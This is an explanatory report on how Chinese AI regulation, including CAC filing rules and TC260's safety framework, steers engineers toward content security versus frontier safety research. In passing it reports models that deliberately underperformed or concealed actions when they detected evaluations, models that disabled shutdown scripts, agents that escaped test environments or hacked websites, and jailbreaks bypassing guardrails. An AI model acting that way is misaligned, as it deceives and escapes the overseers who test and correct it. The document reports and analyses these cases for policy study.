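# How state regulation in China shapes the research agenda of AI engineers

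## The claim, and who directs AI research in China

The Chinese state closely directs the development of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Government agencies have since written binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. In 2025 the State Council added AI+, a programme to spread the technology through the economy. Private firms such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek build most of the well-known models. The state is often a client of such firms and sometimes an investor, and they need a regulator's approval before offering a chatbot to the public.

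A common view is that this arrangement leads AI engineers to study applications and more capable models rather than the social effects and safety of AI. Nathan Lambert, an American who works on language models, came close to this view after touring most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Lambert reported that far fewer researchers there than in the United States had developed opinions about the long-term social risks of their work, and that such questions struck them as "a category error". Lambert first attributed this to humility, then published a correction saying that these researchers had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change.

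Afra Wang, who was on the same trip, doubts that temperament has much to do with it. Wang's *Mandate of AI* (2026) describes an unwritten social contract under which companies leave the hardest questions, such as job losses and inequality, to the state and the academic institutions it funds. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang more bluntly attributes the quiet to censorship and the dismantling of independent groups. But 80,000 Hours' careers guide, *China-related AI safety and governance*, describes a growing number of Chinese organisations doing promising safety work, and in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke judged in December that the Chinese industry can no longer easily treat safety as a minor concern.

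### The argument in five premises

The claim runs several things together. Laid out in steps, it goes:

1. State rules and priorities reach the daily work of AI engineers.
2. They reward applied work and work on more capable models.
3. They discourage research on AI's social effects and safety, or fail to support it.
4. Engineers change what they study as a result.
5. This limits what China brings to international talks on AI safety.

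One can accept some of these claims and reject others. On the state's reach into daily work, Lambert heard many mentions of government interest and help, but no hint that the top levels of government influenced any technical decision about the models. Rules can still reach engineers through a compliance department or a customer, so this is evidence only against the claim that top officials influence technical decisions directly.

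The premise about rewards covers both advancing AI's capabilities and applying it, and each needs separate evidence. Analysts disagree about whether Beijing backs general-purpose AI or mainly wants existing AI in factories and hospitals. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* argues that Beijing mainly wants adoption, and quotes an account of the 2024 session of the national legislature in which proposals for basic research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of task) tended to lose out. The Jamestown Foundation's China Brief (2025) traces support for AGI in party sources and policy documents back to the 2017 plan. If both are partly right, the state rewards both capability and application, and a finding about one tells us little about the other.

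"Discourage" and "fail to support" are also different charges, because having a topic the censors dislike is a different problem from being unable to find a salary. It is harder still to show that either one changes what engineers study, because that requires knowing what they would have studied otherwise. An engineer who never wanted to study surveillance, for example, has not been steered away from it.

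Yaqiu Wang expects Washington to enter international talks under the pressures of an open debate, and Beijing to bring a unified state position. That could be true even if China had many safety scientists, as long as they could not publicly disagree with their government. Some of them do warn about AI risks at home. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects experts' warnings, most of them in Chinese and many from speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, so they are hard to dismiss as a show for foreigners.

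### What counts as which kind of research

Capability research is work to make AI models more powerful, cheaper or more general. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed institute, did this when it trained its Emu3.5 model. Applied research fits existing AI methods to a use such as manufacturing, medicine or policing. For instance, one Beijing robotics company showed Afra Wang's group a machine that takes over-the-counter medicines off pharmacy shelves.

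Societal research asks what AI does to people and institutions, including bias, surveillance, jobs and political power. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 study from MERICS, a German institute that specialises in China, gives a modest example in which researchers funded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences studied the ethical problems of bringing robots into family homes. Frontier safety research is technical work on severe risks from the most capable models, such as deception, help with cyber or biological attacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for frontier risks are the standard Chinese example. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes an assessment that these tests have moved closer to those in the United States and Britain and use some of the same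 methods.

Many projects are hard to classify as either applied work or frontier safety research. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, whose author also joined the spring 2026 tour, describes one example. A developer at a Chinese laboratory told foreign visitors that the team's main difficulty was stopping its AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, from hacking websites. The team needed the fix to sell a product, which makes the work look applied, but it is also a small instance of the problem that frontier safety researchers worry about. A sensible rule is to ask whether the work helps researchers understand more capable models or only fixes the current one, though an outsider often cannot tell.

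Content security is similarly hard to classify. It means keeping a system from producing material that the state forbids. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so a paper on political filtering may carry the same label as a paper on biological weapons. The methods also overlap, since both involve training a model to refuse. Privacy techniques are another mixed case. Chinese companies have studied how to train models without exposing personal data, which addresses a social harm by technical means but leaves open whether the police should hold the data at all. Meituan, a delivery company, does capability research for an applied purpose when it trains its own general-purpose language model to put inside its products.

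### The agencies

Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, maps the bureaucracy and warns that outsiders can only partly see its internal politics. Real power lies with the Communist Party, whose leaders set direction through party commissions and through party committees inside state bodies. The State Council issues the major development plans. Below it, these organisations do most of the work that touches engineers:

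- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and generative AI. It runs the filing system, the registration and security assessment that a public-facing AI service must pass before launch.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology probably wrote the 2017 plan and certainly led its implementation. It advises the leadership on science and funds major national projects.
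- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads on industrial uses of AI, and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, leads AI+. After ChatGPT appeared it also took on the job of coordinating AI policy between ministries, though the government never announced this.
- TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, sits under the CAC and writes the technical standards that give AI rules their content. Its AI Safety Governance Framework now lists loss of control among the risks.
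- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a large think tank under the industry ministry. It tests AI models and writes reports on them.

These bodies have different priorities, and their relative influence shifts. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that policy swings between growth and control depending on how strong the leadership thinks China is. The science ministry led from 2017 to early 2020, when money was plentiful and rules were few. The CAC dominated during the crackdown on technology companies that followed. The shock of ChatGPT and a weak economy then increased the NDRC's influence and weakened the CAC's control. Scholars and companies also influenced policy in that period by objecting to a strict draft of the generative AI rules in 2023, and the final text included many of their suggestions. According to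 Lingua Sinica's correspondent, the laboratories side with the NDRC but depend on the CAC for their permits.

### Where engineers work

Universities are the natural place for societal research, and state grants pay for part of it. MERICS found in 2021 that Chinese academic work on AI ethics mostly discussed concepts and proposed frameworks, and that few studies critically examined specific applications. It also cautioned against treating all of this work as state-driven, since individual scholars started many of the projects. Universities also do technical safety research, for example at Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab.

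State-backed laboratories, which government founded or funds, include BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* points out that safety is one of many functions at these laboratories and competes with the others for resources. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to an exception because it has a dedicated safety programme, but it also releases its own family of language models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the TC260 working group on AI safety standards, so he is involved in both the research and the standards.

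Companies build most of China's AI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) credits innovation at private technology firms with most of the growth in Chinese AI, and state support with making the industry more competitive. The companies have close ties to universities, and some have close ties to the state. Lambert found that current students make up a large share of the core contributors at the laboratories on the tour. Afra Wang notes that the lead investor in DeepSeek at its new $50 billion valuation is the national fund Beijing created to finance chip-making.

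A fourth organization that often comes up, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is hardly a workplace. It launched in February 2025 as a network of people who already worked at universities, laboratories and think tanks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

### Four ways to steer research

A state can forbid a line of research, require one, pay for one, or leave one unfunded. Each leaves different traces.

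**Forbidding** shows up in sanctions. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and later warned against a proposed national online identity system. According to Yaqiu Wang, the authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended Lao's account. This shows that the state punishes some criticism of surveillance. Better evidence that the threat changes what engineers study would be people who dropped a topic after a warning, or a subject on which Chinese papers became rarer after a crackdown while foreign papers did not. Individual cases can be ambiguous. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates a September 2026 essay in which a DeepSeek engineer, Liu Shengyu, discusses how AI might divide society and breaks off one thought for fear that the censors would block it. Yet the essay circulated widely and was still online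 days later, so it is evidence of both self-censorship and room to speak.

**Requiring** means making certain work a condition of doing business. Its effect can be seen in staff time, through the test sets a company builds and the teams it hires because a rule took effect. Filing with the CAC is the obvious case. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that the official idea of safety behind this requirement puts political security first. Such duties might crowd out other safety work, or they might train people and build testing systems that frontier safety work can later use. They also leave companies some room. Lingua Sinica's correspondent tested models from several firms under the same regulator and found those of Z.ai and Moonshot AI more willing to address sensitive subjects than those of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

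**Paying** covers grants, investment funds, subsidised computing and government contracts. RAND lists an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups among the tools. Large sums are weak evidence of influence by themselves, because the money may go to firms that would have done the same work anyway. To test for this, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, compared Chinese facial recognition firms whose police contracts came with a lot of data against those whose contracts came with little. They measured this by how much surveillance video each police agency could collect. The data-rich contracts led firms to develop substantially more commercial AI software. This is good evidence, but only for applied work in one industry.

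**Leaving a field unfunded** is the hardest kind of influence to attribute to anyone. The ChinaTalk essay on safety funding argues that the main bottleneck for Chinese safety research is "not ideological but material". Its author met capable people in Beijing who wanted to work on safety full-time and found almost no posts. If researchers moved into safety soon after money appeared, that would support the diagnosis. Private donors and companies can neglect a field too, so blaming the state also requires showing that the government funds comparable work but not safety, or that its rules keep other funders out.

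### Why a difference between countries is not enough

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies of AI practitioners, cites a 2023 comparison by Di in which American practitioners worried that big data would deepen racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions. The review also shows that European practitioners often learned to care about privacy from EU law. So governments in many places shape what engineers notice, and the effect depends on the rule. The evidence is skewed, since more than half of the reviewed studies recruited participants in the United States or Britain.

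Several other things could produce the Chinese result. The defence-policy magazine War on the Rocks describes price wars among some 5,100 AI firms, and a company fighting for survival has few resources for research that brings in no customers. Computing power is also scarce. Technicians at Moonshot AI called safety research "overrated" and gave their limited computing power as a reason not to study the dangers of superintelligence. Ordinary career pressure matters as well. In *Navigating ethical boundaries*, Di and Nishikawa interviewed 98 technology workers in China and the United States about conflicts between their principles and their employers' practices, and one of the three common responses was to go along with the logic of the market. The state may contribute to some of these pressures, for example when provincial governments fund rival firms, but showing that would take separate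 evidence.

The first-hand reports also need care. Lambert, Afra Wang and Lingua Sinica's correspondent were all on the same tour, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from three separate visits would be. The people they met were trying to make a good impression, and a researcher who avoids a political question in front of foreign visitors may hold strong views in private. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes a professor from China who calls the country's AI companies "very application oriented", but describes its international evidence as too limited for more than speculation.

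Better evidence comes from studies that follow the same firms or people through a change in rules or money, or that compare otherwise similar groups with different exposure to the state. Beraja and colleagues could do this because contracts and software leave records. There is usually no such record when an engineer decides not to begin a study, so the evidence on those decisions consists largely of interviews, with all their weaknesses.

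## What "safety" means in Chinese rules and in AI research

The everyday Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". A seat belt is an *anquan* belt, and the country's main intelligence agency is the Ministry of State *Anquan*. The word appears in the Chinese name of the standards committee TC260 and in the title of the committee's main document on AI risk. Official translators make it part of "cybersecurity" in the name and "safety" in the title. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI, writes "safety/security" to avoid choosing.

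In Chinese politics the word *anquan* also suggests public order. The analysts Paul Triolo and Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, describe this in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Triolo writes that *anquan* has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control, but thinks this is beginning to change. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators described the working definition as security and information control. Graylin also found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own.

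An engineer told to work on *anquan* could end up filtering content. For example, a new hire on a chatbot company's *anquan* team may have joined to study whether models deceive people. Nobody has banned that research, and it fits the team's name, but the company can launch without it. The company cannot launch until it completes its filing with the regulator, which cares a great deal about how the chatbot handles politics. The team's urgent job is therefore to find prompts that produce forbidden text and stop the model from answering them.

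### Three kinds of work, and four cases

Content security concerns what a system tells the public, and the state decides what counts as a failure, so even a true statement can count as one. Cybersecurity protects computers and data from attackers. In AI it covers stolen model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. Frontier safety covers the misuse of highly capable models and models that act against the people overseeing them. It overlaps with cybersecurity when a model can carry out cyberattacks. If Beijing lifted its limits on political speech, much content security work would lose its purpose, but a model that hides its abilities would be just as dangerous.

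Checking that a chatbot refuses a forbidden political question is plainly content security. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) put such questions to Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3. The model avoided answering and suggested another topic when asked to evaluate Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, or to explain what happened on 4 June 1989. It gave a detailed reply when asked to evaluate Donald Trump. A company's own testers would count the refusals as passes. They know the right result in advance and only have to read the output.

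A deceptive model may behave well only while someone is testing it, so a tester has to compare its behaviour with and without signs of a test, or look for evidence inside the model. Chinese standards-writers now count frontier safety problems like this as *anquan* too, and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes reported cases. Some models, on detecting an evaluation, deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better result. Others, when told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.

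Defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its restrictions, are harder to classify. In the same document, TC260 describes attackers who insert malicious instructions so that a model bypasses its guardrails and produces "unlawful information". In China, such information can include weapon instructions or a banned account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A filter that recognises disguised requests could block both, and its designer could honestly describe it as either kind of work. The difference is which attacks the designer tested it against.

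For example, the state think tank CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for help with cyberattacks. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that the models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks. A company could block nearly every question about Tiananmen and still have results like these. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the new framework by the state radio site 央广网, says that an official at a CAC technical centre named routine professional testing of guardrails as a gap China urgently needs to fill.

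"Value alignment" is the most confusing case because people use the phrase for different goals. Alignment to a user's intent means that the model tries to do what the user actually wants. Framework 3.0 uses the phrase in its discussion of training data, where TC260 warns that false or biased material can disturb a model's value alignment and even lead it to produce unlawful information, so the standard is partly a legal one. The two goals conflict when a user asks about 4 June 1989, because the user wants an account and the official values require silence. According to ChinAI, CAICT lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of fast-improving models, which is closer to what frontier safety researchers mean by the phrase.

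Developers outside China also override users. HRIC cites a July 2026 study by Meta's Oversight Board of ten leading models, some from outside China. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, compared with 14% for more permissive ones. Making a model keep to a given set of values under pressure is also much the same technical problem whoever chose the values. An engineer who solves it for official values has learned something useful to frontier safety, but has not shown that the model serves the person using it.

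### The TC260 framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260, guided by the CAC, has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework during national cybersecurity week every September since 2024. Version 1.0 sorted risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from using it. Version 2.0 added a third category for indirect effects, such as those on employment and ethics, and version 3.0 keeps all three categories.

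Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework appeared on 9 September 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, it named risks including biased training data, leaks of personal data, deepfakes, access to knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, and disruption to employment. It also included an explicit loss-of-control scenario. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. AI Safety in China judged at the time that the framework covered frontier risks substantially.

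Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, went further on both loss of control and weapons. TC260 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence before an AI system starts seeking power, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. The proposed remedies include human control at critical stages and, for extreme situations, circuit breakers and "one-click control" (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*).

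The drafters warned that terrorists might obtain nuclear, biological, chemical or missile knowledge through AI systems that retrieve information, and proposed keeping sensitive data in these fields out of training. They called this danger "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", meaning that dangerous know-how spreads to the wrong people, which can happen even with a model that always follows its instructions. Anyone who counts mentions of "loss of control" in Chinese documents will therefore mix up this problem with that of AI escaping human control.

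Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. TC260 wrote in the preface that AI is already showing signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction escape human prediction and control. It put the cases of models resisting shutdown or gaming their evaluations in the section on risks inherent in models, and described them as incidents that have already occurred. It also gave AI agents and robots their own categories, and added the threat of an agent launching a cyberattack on its own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task.

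The same version shows how wide *anquan* remains. Its list of inherent risks includes supply cut-offs caused by the export controls of "individual countries", an obvious reference to American limits on chip sales. A Korean analysis of the full text, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, finds that it covers all the catastrophic risks in the American debate and adds others, such as cognitive warfare and unlawful information that threatens ideological security. A Chinese engineer could cite Framework 3.0 to support research on deceptive models, political filtering or Chinese-made chips.

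None of the framework's three versions is binding on companies. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said in a state television interview that a regulator can still use the framework as a yardstick when judging companies, and that following it may win customers' trust. The interview appears in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) on the Hangzhou news site 杭州网.

The framework matters more for the standards based on it than for its own text. Sheehan and Singer compare it with the voluntary AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding requirements much faster. Four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect within the following year. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

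Frontier risks have been slower to enter Chinese rules. AI Safety in China noted that the country's first national standards on AI security, finished in 2025, dealt with current harms instead. Rules on agents may be an exception. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a risk and, The Straits Times reports, require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour. But TC260's 90-page study of agents concentrated on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, according to the summary in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

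### What gets priority

Framework 2.0 lists nearly thirty risks without making clear which matter most to the leadership. CAICT ranked risks in a November 2025 report on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, the report weighed each risk by its severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Severe harms that already occur ranked highest, and leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority. Loss of control to human-level AI was rated "medium-low" because CAICT considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for that risk. The report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president had stressed those risks in public.

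This method will rank almost any danger low until it starts to happen. Since CAICT made its list, escaped OpenAI agents have broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and Kimi K3 has got past the barriers of a British government test environment, in August. Neither incident comes close to an AI that competes with humans for power, but they make smaller losses of control a present problem, which should rank higher by CAICT's own criteria.

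The CAICT report also compared safety tests in China and abroad. Their techniques overlap, but foreign tests tend to look for frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. A July 2026 report by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group points to one source of this difference. According to HRIC's summary, the report found that political requirements are increasingly part of China's technical standards for generative AI. These standards treat content that departs from narratives approved by the Communist Party as a content security risk, so it is restricted or removed before publication.

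HRIC campaigns against Chinese censorship, but Sheehan and Singer, who approach the subject from AI policy, also conclude that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. When a political rule is written into a technical standard, it becomes one more test for the model to pass, alongside tests for privacy or discrimination, and engineers can work on it without discussing politics.

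### Does the broad word crowd out frontier safety?

One argument is that regulation crowds out other safety work because a company has a limited number of engineers and chips. It first assigns them to the parts of *anquan* that regulators enforce, which are largely about content. Once it has done that work, it can truthfully report that it invests in safety, so it feels little pressure to do the rest.

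Some evidence fits this account. Graylin found that loss-of-control risk was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities and that some developers already considered the existing rules burdensome. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, from May 2026, describes people in the industry as still focused mainly on practical matters such as filing, content compliance and American chip restrictions. According to ChinAI, the first edition of CAICT's benchmark, in April 2024, tested models for traits such as an appetite for power, while the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

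But this does not show that content rules pushed the other work out. Hallucination is an accuracy problem, so CAICT's narrower benchmark is weak evidence that censorship displaced anything. Even without content rules, the companies might have neglected research on loss of control, since it brings in no revenue. Several developers instead told Graylin that American chip controls leave them with less computing power for testing. This explanation serves their interests, but a shortage of computing power would limit safety research however safety is defined.

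The opposite argument is that a broad word makes frontier safety research easier to justify. Since 2024, a Chinese professor who has to justify a study of deceptive models to administrators and funders has been able to cite a document written under the CAC's guidance, and to describe the work with a term the party already uses. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, made a similar point about version 2.0 of the document, writing in an official explainer that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

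Some institutions appear to be using this room. Triolo reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory now treats safety as an engineering problem, rather than mainly as content moderation or compliance, and tests models and agents throughout their development. Official support for this work may not be very strong, however. In May 2026, a speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that frontier safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials had not made up their minds about it. DigiChina's *Forum*, on Xi Jinping's speech at the Shanghai conference, found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the same sense as foreign safety researchers.

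Both arguments can be right about different employers. A company that needs approval for a chatbot has reason to spend its safety budget on content first. A state-backed laboratory with its own safety programme has more to gain from a word that links its research to a national priority. This fits Graylin's impression that some safety institutions were paying more attention to loss of control even as companies ignored it. But he and Triolo were reporting from the same conference, and neither measured how many people work on each problem.

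A change in the rules could soon provide a better test. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. If the final text requires companies to check whether an agent resists shutdown, they will have the same kind of reason to staff that work as they now have for political filtering.

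## What the law requires of AI developers and what it leaves free

China has no general AI law. Its regulators have issued rules for one use of the technology at a time, and the CAC has led most of them. Six matter most to engineers:

| Subject | Issuer | Date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | CAC and three other agencies | December 2021, in force 1 March 2022 | Let users turn recommendations off; keep promoted content in line with official values; register influential algorithms |
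| Synthetic media, such as deepfakes | CAC and two other agencies | November 2022, in force 10 January 2023 | Review prompts and outputs; watermark generated content; remind users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice |
| Generative AI | CAC and six other agencies | July 2023, in force 15 August 2023 | Keep training data and output lawful; assess and file public services |
| Labelling of AI content | CAC and three other agencies | March 2025, in force 1 September 2025 | Add a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata |
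| AI companions | CAC and four other agencies | 10 April 2026, in force 15 July 2026 | Step in when a user is at risk; offer no virtual partners or relatives to minors |
| Ethics review of AI research | Industry ministry and nine other bodies | 2 April 2026 | Have an ethics committee review projects before they start |

The party's worries about online content led to the first two rules. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, notes that the term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the recommendation rules. Under these rules, a news app must "actively transmit positive energy", and its staff must be able to intervene manually when a trending topic departs from official values. They also bar unreasonable price discrimination and protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Finally, they created the algorithm registry, where companies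 describe any algorithm that could sway public opinion and submit their own assessment of its security.

The synthetic media rules introduced watermarks, and the 2025 measures made the labelling duty much more specific. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names labelling as one of the two main reasons enforcement of AI rules became stricter this year.

The companion rules require companies whose products offer continuous emotional interaction to take "necessary intervention measures" when a user seems suicidal, and to notify a guardian or emergency contact. A December 2025 draft would also have required a person to take over the conversation. According to AI Safety in China, the final version dropped this requirement and exempted everyday tools such as tutoring bots, but strengthened the protection of children. Even the softer version worried companies. The China analyst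 Samm Sacks reports in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* that some firms removed their AI agents from app stores altogether, as the strictest possible way of complying.

The ethics rules apply to research as well as products. The science ministry's general rules on ethics review have covered AI since December 2023. The 2026 regulation requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which the draft had required only "where conditions permit". They may pay an outside centre to do the review instead. High-risk projects need a second review by experts, and the same centre cannot do both reviews. The 2023 list of such projects includes systems that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems in settings where people could get hurt. CAICT and another state institute plan to write the detailed standards, so it is too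 early to tell whether the reviews will change what researchers do or only add paperwork.

### Preparing a chatbot for launch

Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. This clearly includes a general chatbot that a start-up offers to the public using its own language model.

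The measures contain no thresholds. These are in a national standard that TC260 drafted, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. The standard is officially only "recommended", but AI Safety in China reports that regulators treat it as a requirement in practice, because companies must submit their keyword lists and test sets when they file.

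The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", such as pornography and inciting subversion, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, concern sensitive services such as medical advice.

Before training, the team checks a random sample from each proposed data source, such as a website or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which mainly means the first 29 risks, the team may not collect from that source. It samples the data again after collection and applies the same limit. The team must then filter all the data it keeps. A large encyclopaedia would probably pass the sampling checks, since only a small share of its articles touch on Chinese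 politics, but the filtering should remove those articles. To check the filtering, people review at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. An automated check covers at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean.

Next the team fine-tunes the model on examples that people have labelled. A companion standard on labelling requires at least 200 safety examples for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in total. A reviewer has to approve each one, whereas examples that teach the model useful skills need only spot checks. The drafters originally wanted safety examples to make up 30% of all labelled data, but settled for 3%.

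The team also builds a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week. Each risk in the core-values group needs at least 200 keywords, and each kind of discrimination needs at least 100. These minimums account for 2,500 keywords, and the team can distribute the other 7,500 as it likes.

The team then writes at least 2,000 test questions designed to draw out the 31 risks, and updates them monthly. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and software checks its answers to another sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. This threshold applies to the model's raw output, and the keyword filter in the finished service can catch some of the remaining bad answers.

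A separate test covers refusals. It uses two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each set, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. A chatbot that avoided every question about Chinese history would fail, so the team has to teach it to tell permitted questions about sensitive subjects from forbidden ones, which is harder than writing a list of banned words.

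Finally, the start-up applies to its local CAC office. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages and a review that typically takes two to five months. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that companies run 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, far more than the standard's minimum. If the start-up had built its chatbot on another company's filed model, it would only have to register with the local office. Either way, it must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. After launch, it must monitor what users type, suspend those who keep entering forbidden material, and repeat its safety assessment after every important upgrade.

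None of these tests measures what the model can do. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, the model passes if it refuses, even if it knows the answer and would give it to someone who phrased the question more cleverly. The standard also requires checks for hidden backdoors and monitoring for malicious prompts, but those are cybersecurity measures. AI Safety in China found that an early technical document mentioned deception, self-replication, malware, and biological or chemical weapons. The drafters removed the reference from the draft national standard and did not restore it.

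The standard does more for research on social effects than one might expect. It requires at least 50 test questions for each of nine kinds of discrimination, or 450 in all, compared with 400 for breaches of core values. But these questions test what a chatbot writes, so they will not show whether an employer's hiring software rejects more women, and no one has to find that out to file.

### The same model inside the laboratory

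Article 2 of the measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. In July, Han Kun Law Offices (2023) noted that the measures exclude both research and internal applications, and that they are more lenient toward immature services than the April draft was.

The exemption removes the requirements for the filing, the keyword list and the test questions. It also removes the 5% limit on data sources and the 2023 duties to set labelling rules, handle user complaints and report illegal output. The team can let the model produce any output for the researchers. Without the CAC's approval, it could train the model to deceive its overseers to test whether a detector catches it, or remove the model's refusals to find out how much information about pathogens it can provide.

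Laws on personal data, intellectual property and state secrets still apply, as do the ethics rules. An ethics committee could delay the pathogen experiment or require precautions, but committees at many Western universities could do the same, so it seems wrong to describe this oversight as discouraging safety research.

The exemption helps universities more than companies, because companies usually hope to launch their models. Under the standard, assessors examine at least a tenth of the records of checks made before data collection. A company that skipped those checks while its model was an internal experiment would have no records to show. Companies therefore have good reason to follow the content rules from the start, even in work that the law exempts.

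Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been another gap in the rules. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) explains that Chinese rules have so far mainly covered public online services inside the country, and that companies treated the release of weights on international platforms as research. The article cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. The companies may have tested more models without publishing the results, but such a low share is what one would expect where the law requires neither the tests nor their publication.

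A legal ban cannot explain any shortage of frontier safety research in China. The law allows engineers to study deceptive models, though they need funding to do so.

### Who pays for safety work

Companies readily pay for help with filing. By 31 October 2026, they had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications built on filed models, including 133 services and 224 applications added in September and October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

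ChinaTalk gives a much larger total of more than 6,000, which it describes as approved companies in one place and filings in another. They must be filings, since Alibaba alone accounts for 67 products and algorithms, and the total probably includes entries in the older algorithm registry. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that even the official counts do not equal the number of models or companies.

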